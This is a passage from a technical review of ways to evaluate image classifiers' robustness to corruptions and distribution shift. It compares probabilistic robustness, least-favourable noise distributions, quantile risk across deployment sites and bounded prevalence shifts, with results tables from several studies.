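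These limits cover only the 15 corruptions in the benchmark, and they assume that the five severities of each corruption are equally common. If deployed images were more heavily pixelated, ResNet-18's lead could be larger and the 14% limit lower. Treating each corruption at each severity as a separate condition would remove the assumption of equally common severities, but it requires errors for each severity.

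### Random changes to an image

Another line of research uses small random changes to an image instead of named conditions. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier $f$ at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is the chance that such a change leaves the prediction correct:

$$\text{PR}(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\omega}\,[f(x+\delta) = y]$$

The change $\delta$ alters each pixel by at most a radius $\gamma$, and the perturbation distribution $\omega$ gives the probability of each change. A classifier's score is the average over test images. An adversarial test checks only whether any harmful change exists within the radius.

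The distribution $\omega$ serves the same purpose as frequency weights, and researchers usually assume it. In 12 of the 15 evaluation papers that Zhao reviewed, the changes are random noise added to the input. Only two cover changes such as rotation.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven image datasets. Its main scores assume uniform noise. The study also tried Gaussian and Laplace noise, but did not fit any of the three to real photographs. The table shows its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

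| Training | Accuracy on clean images | PR, uniform noise | PR, Gaussian noise | PR, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 61.7% | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| With uniform noise added | 94.2% | 82.3% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% |

The ordinary network's score falls by 17 to 18 points when the assumed noise changes from uniform to either of the other two. The ranking of the three networks stays the same.

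Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness, and that the improvement comes "for free" with protection against attacks. For this network, however, the six adversarial methods lowered accuracy on clean images by between 7 and 21 points.

The scores don't fully reflect this drawback because they count only images that the classifier gets right without noise. At a radius of 0.03, the adversarially trained network scores 99.6% and the ordinary one 97.6%. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy on clean images gives the share of all noisy images it labels correctly, ignoring the few that noise might change from wrong to right. This share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At that radius, the ordinary network is therefore the better choice however many images are noisy,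 despite its lower robustness score.

At a radius of 0.1, the adversarially trained network is better on noisy images. By the flip-point formula, it has the lower total error if more than 33% of images have uniform noise of this strength, or more than 23% have Gaussian noise. If between 23% and 33% of images are noisy, the choice of classifier therefore depends on which type of noise is assumed.

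*PRBench* also combines accuracy, both kinds of robustness, training time and the gap between training and test results into one score. Its main version weights these equally, so it has the same problem as the mCE.

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied the *PRBench* procedure to microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They replaced the noise with six natural corruptions, including defocus, motion blur and changes in brightness. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 90.7% on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness was 77% under changes in colour saturation, 66% under defocus and 40% under motion blur. ResNet-50 scored 72% under defocus but was no better than ResNet-18 under saturation changes and only half a point better under motion blur.

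The study says that such corruptions are common in practice, but it doesn't report how often they occur or how strong they are in pathology laboratories. The separate scores are still useful because a laboratory whose scanner often loses focus has a reason to prefer ResNet-50, while one whose images vary mainly in saturation does not.

### Searching for the least favourable distribution

An assessor can rarely justify any particular perturbation distribution, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, argue. They propose to define a set $\mathcal{P}$ of admissible distributions and use the lowest score that any of them gives:

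$$\text{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\omega}\,[f(x+\delta)=y]$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single distribution, the score is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution within the radius, one of them always produces the most harmful change, so the score equals adversarial robustness. The assessor chooses a set of distributions instead of a single one, which is easier to defend only if the assessor has grounds for excluding some distributions.

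Wang and colleagues search the set with a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, spread and weight. A small network sets these values for each image. The program draws random changes from the mixture at low resolution, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, and limits each pixel's change to the radius. It then trains the small network to make the changes cause as many mistakes as possible on training images, while keeping the classifier fixed. Finally, it draws new changes for the test images and counts how many predictions stay correct.

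The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255, or about 0.06. All scores cover only images that the network classifies correctly before they are changed. WRN-50 is a wider version of ResNet-50.

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Least favourable mixture found | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| WRN-50 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% | 6.9% |
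| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 5.8% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 0.5% |

ResNet-18 ranks first under uniform noise but third under the least favourable mixture, while ResNet-50 moves from third to first.

ResNet-50's lead is partly due to a weaker search. The small network needs a feature extractor to summarise each image, and these results used each classifier's own extractor. When Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18's features to search for changes that fool ResNet-50, ResNet-50's score fell from 86.8% to 80.1%. The method searches for the lowest score, so 80.1% is the better estimate. With ResNet-18's features for every classifier, the ranking is the same, but ResNet-50's lead over ResNet-18 shrinks from more than ten points to about four.

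Other results show that the search stops short of the minimum. Mixtures that can depend on both the image and its label include every mixture that depends on the label alone, so their lowest score can't be higher than the lowest label-only score. Yet for ResNet-18, the search found 76.3% with both and 64.9% with the label alone. Wang and colleagues describe stronger dependence as consistently giving lower scores, which these figures contradict. In a test on a small set of images, a three-part mixture lowered the score to 39% after 100 rounds of training and 25% after 500. The main results used 50 rounds.

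Wang and colleagues show that a limited mixture can only give a score at or above the true minimum. A published score of 76% therefore means that the classifier gets 76% of changed images right under at least one admissible distribution, but it may do worse under others.

The search can also give results that are too cautious for ordinary use. It uses the classifier's mistakes but no data on real sensors, so it may select patterns that no camera produces. Wang and colleagues suggest that parts of the mixture could represent fog, motion blur or low light, but the method does not link them to these conditions. An assessor with measurements from a particular sensor could restrict $\mathcal{P}$ to distributions that fit those measurements.

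### The worst condition and the worst sites

Scoring a classifier by its highest error over a list of conditions requires no probabilities. For both VGG-19 and ResNet-18, the worst of the 15 corruptions is impulse noise, with errors of 87.7% and 84.0%. ResNet-18 therefore ranks higher under this rule, even for a camera that produces impulse noise once in a million pictures. The result also depends on how strong the benchmark's designers made their harshest corruption. The rule is too cautious when the worst condition is rare and does no special harm, unless attackers can choose the condition.

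Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a rule between the average and the worst case. They treat deployments, such as camera traps or hospitals, as random draws from a larger population. If $R$ is a classifier's average loss at a randomly drawn site, they score it by the smallest $t$ for which

$$\mathbb{P}(R \le t) \ge \alpha$$

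With $\alpha = 0.9$, the classifier's score is the performance it meets or exceeds at 90% of sites. The score is its performance at the median site when $\alpha = 0.5$ and at the worst site when $\alpha = 1$. This doesn't require identifying or counting the conditions, because each site has its own mix of them.

They tested this on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures of 182 animal species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. Their training method, EQRM, fits a smooth distribution to the losses at the training cameras and minimises a chosen quantile of it. Lower values in the table are better.

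| Training method | Mean loss | Median camera | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM (looks for stable patterns) | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| GroupDRO (targets the worst group) | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Ordinary training beat IRM on the mean, at the median camera and at the worst camera, but lost to it at the 90% quantile. The choice of $\alpha$ can therefore reverse a ranking, just as frequency weights can. GroupDRO, which trains for the worst known site, did worse than ordinary training even at the worst of the new test cameras.

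The quantile rule requires results from many sites. The chance that $m$ independently drawn sites all fall below the true $\alpha$ quantile is $\alpha^m$. It therefore takes 29 sites to be 95% confident that the worst observed site is at least as bad as the 90% quantile, and 299 sites for the 99% quantile. The 48 test cameras are enough for about the 94% quantile. Eastwood and colleagues say they can't meaningfully compare quantiles on datasets with only four or six sites.

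The sites must also come from the same population as the buyer's. Eastwood and colleagues warn that the iWildCam test cameras may not meet this condition, because the makers of WILDS tend to choose harder test sites. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the rule becomes as cautious as the worst case, and the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the worst observed site. A quantile also ignores how badly a classifier does at the remaining sites, so two classifiers with the same 90% quantile could perform very differently at the other 10%.

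### Bounded changes in known conditions

An operator who knows last year's prevalences may want to know how much a plausible change could hurt the classifier's performance. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) start from the present distribution and look for the most harmful change of limited size.

They describe each change on the log-odds scale. If a condition has prevalence $\pi$, a change of size $\delta$ multiplies its odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, by $e^\delta$. For fog with a prevalence of 5%, changes of up to 1 in either direction allow anything from 1.9% to 12.5%, and changes of up to 2 allow 0.7% to 28%. The prevalence can also depend on other recorded facts, so an operator could change the probability of fog in winter only. With several conditions, the changes form a list $\delta$, and the worst case is

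$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ limits the total size of the changes.

Reweighting existing images gives unstable estimates for large changes, and searching for the worst change this way is slow. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the error by

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

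The list $g$ and the matrix $H$ come from the current data and measure how strongly errors are associated with each condition. Suppose fog raises a classifier's error by 40 percentage points and appears in 5% of images. For $\delta = 1$, the $g$ term adds 1.9 points to the overall error and the $H$ term adds 0.9, for a total of 2.8, while the exact increase is 3.0. The approximation gets worse as the changes get larger.

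Thams and colleagues tested the method on a network that labels faces as male or female. They used artificial faces whose attributes, such as glasses, baldness and lipstick, had known probabilities, and allowed 31 of these probabilities to change within $\lambda = 2$. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average under the worst changes found, while the approximation had predicted 86.3%. A search based on reweighting found changes that reduced accuracy less, to 88.9%, but it estimated their accuracy at 82.1%. The search took about 2 seconds, compared with a hundredth of a second for the approximation.

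In one typical result, the changes included a rise in baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and a fall in lipstick use among young women from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random changes of the same size reduced accuracy as much. An operator can judge whether such changes could happen, which is much harder to do with an average or a worst-case score.

The method needs a label for every condition on every test image and a choice of $\lambda$, which limits the size of the shift. With $\lambda = 8$, accuracy in the face experiment fell by an average of 23 points. Setting the limit too high leads to absurd cases, such as a medical example by Thams and colleagues in which, under the worst unrestricted change, doctors order a laboratory test for every healthy patient and for no sick ones.

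The method can also be too optimistic because, like other forms of reweighting, it can't account for thicker fog unless the labels record thickness, or for a condition that is absent from the data.

To compare two classifiers, the evaluator should apply the method to the difference between their mistakes, as with the linear programme. Otherwise each classifier is scored under the change that is worst for it, and the two scores apply to different deployments.

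### Publishing errors so that users can choose the weights

If errors are listed by condition and severity, users can weight them by how often each condition occurs in their own deployment, whether they know the exact frequencies or only ranges. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) lists the 15 ImageNet-C results separately. ANT, which adds learned noise during training, has an mCE of 63%, against 65% for AugMix. ANT scores 26 to 29 points better on the three noises, while AugMix is ahead on nine of the other 12 corruptions.

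ANT has a lower raw error than AugMix on corrupted images if noise makes up more than about 12% of them and the other 12 corruptions are equally common. Noise makes up a fifth of the images in ImageNet-C, so ANT ranks first on that benchmark. Greene's photographs from around New York contained almost no noise as strong as the benchmark's, so AugMix would probably be the better choice for similar photographs. ANT might be better for a security camera that works in the dark.

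The table should give raw error rates instead of ratios to a baseline. For ImageNet-C, that is 76 numbers per classifier, one for clean images and one for each corruption at each severity. A user whose fog is always thick can then put all the weight for fog on the higher severities.

Benchmark makers could also publish every prediction. For 50,000 images, each in 75 altered versions, this would be 3.75 million labels per classifier, or about 7.5 megabytes at two bytes per label. Users could then compare two classifiers image by image and compute errors for subsets the makers never defined, such as foggy pictures of boats.
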